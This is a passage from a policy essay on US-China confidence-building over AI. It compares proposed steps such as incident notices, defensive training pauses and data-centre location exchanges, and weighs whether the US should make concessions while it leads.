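Both governments would also have to believe in the danger at the same time. In 1969 China could count the Soviet divisions on its border, but no one can measure the risk of losing control of AI so directly. James Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, said at the October event that arms control was not yet a suitable model because the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the necessary data. A serious accident could change this quickly, although the two governments might blame each other.

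AI is therefore more like the danger of accidental nuclear war than like a common enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed several useful agreements to reduce that danger, but they did not become partners.

### The proposed first steps compared

Many Chinese and American proposals for first steps overlap. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends exchanging information about AI failures and accidents, setting up crisis channels, and agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses. *Beyond the AI Race* adds talks to agree on what key terms mean, and joint or parallel exercises in which officials would practise responding to an AI failure that looked like an attack.

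Xiao also writes that Western officials tend to expect rules and transparency to build trust, while Chinese officials more often see trust as something the two sides need before they cooperate. An American request for inspections may therefore look to Beijing like a demand to expose secrets to a government it has no reason to trust. Xiao proposes starting with cooperation that needs little trust and aims only to prevent miscalculation.

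The table compares seven proposed steps. The third column covers what a rival could learn about the other side's aims or conduct.

| Step | Cost to the giver | What the rival learns | How the giver can reverse it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Embarrassment, and clues to its weaknesses | Whether it admits failures it could have hidden | Stop sending them | It can leave out the worst incidents |
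| Sharing test methods | Small, if it holds back dangerous details | How seriously it takes safety | Stop sharing, though the rival keeps what it has learned | The methods may help the rival build better models |
| Notice of large training runs | Early warning of its progress | Whether its statements match other intelligence | Stop giving notice | Nobody can confirm that the list is complete |
| Defensive pause | Lost sales and part of its lead | Whether it will delay a gain, if the pause covers military use | Release the model | The rival can use the time to catch up |
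| Data-centre locations | Secrecy, especially for military sites | Whether it is hiding large sites | It cannot, except by building new sites in secret | The list could help an attacker choose targets |
| Supervised use of a restricted model | Risk of theft, and a safer rival | Whether it will help the rival defend itself | End access | The rival may learn how to copy the model |
| Chips held abroad | Control of a valuable asset | That it would lose something by breaking its word | Only if the host returns the chips | The host could seize them unfairly |

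Incident notices are the easiest place to start. Chan suggests "selective sharing", beginning with a few incidents and even with information already public. This would prove almost nothing about either side's aims, but officials would get practice using the channel, and a prompt notice could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

*Before parity* proposes a defensive pause. When a new model clearly surpassed everything else in a dangerous ability, its developer would hold it back while others repaired their defences. The United States would observe the pause while it was ahead, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead.

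If the rival is six months behind, a three-month pause gives up half the lead, so it could be a real concession. Whether it would persuade Beijing that American aims are peaceful depends on who may use the model during the pause. If American spies could use it to find flaws in Chinese networks while everyone else waited, even an expansionist United States would gladly agree to the pause. A pause that also bound the government would be much better evidence, but Beijing would have no reliable way to check that the government was complying.

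Exchanging the locations of data centres would be weaker evidence of a country's aims, because satellites can already find most large commercial sites, but it would be easier to verify. A rival can check every address, and a large site missing from the list would be a clear warning. Barnett also wants this exchange because any later limit on training would need such a list. The objection that the list would give a rival targets is serious, although some theorists think that vulnerability could help. Hatz describes one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country's ability to disable the other's data centres would deter both from trying to dominate through AI.

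*Before parity* also proposes that Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to check the software of selected Chinese companies, in return for Chinese restraint. This would make China safer without giving it the model. But the companies would have to show their code to Americans, and Chinese officials might refuse for the same reason they distrusted the testing of H200 chips in the United States.

### The case for not conceding while ahead

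*Before parity* advises the United States not to exploit its lead or "extend cooperation prematurely". It cites China's long record of espionage and of planting cyberweapons in other countries' networks, and argues that deeper cooperation should depend on a measurable change in that behaviour. It also predicts that serious conversation about controlling AI will begin only once China has comparable models, just as the superpowers became serious about nuclear arms control only after the Soviet Union caught up.

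Singer's objection is narrower. He supports talks on testing but rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety promises. China could abandon those promises at any time and its companies could still use the chips for years, which is a good reason not to make chips the first concession.

Waiting also carries risks. The spring essay repeated an estimate from Anthropic's founder that others would match Mythos within six to twelve months, and by October Chinese models had nearly caught up on general benchmarks. A lead that lasts only months leaves little time to use it in bargaining. Hatz's review also describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A government that waits for parity may therefore begin serious talks when both sides have the strongest reason to rush.

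The United States could also use its lead to propose rules that keep it ahead, but the Baruch Plan of 1946 is a discouraging precedent. In that plan, the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

While one side leads, concessions are therefore most promising when they do not require the other side to stay behind. Incident notices, a reciprocal pause and an exchange of data-centre locations all meet this condition, and none would give China chips. A freeze on training at today's level would not meet it as long as Chinese leaders believed they were still behind.
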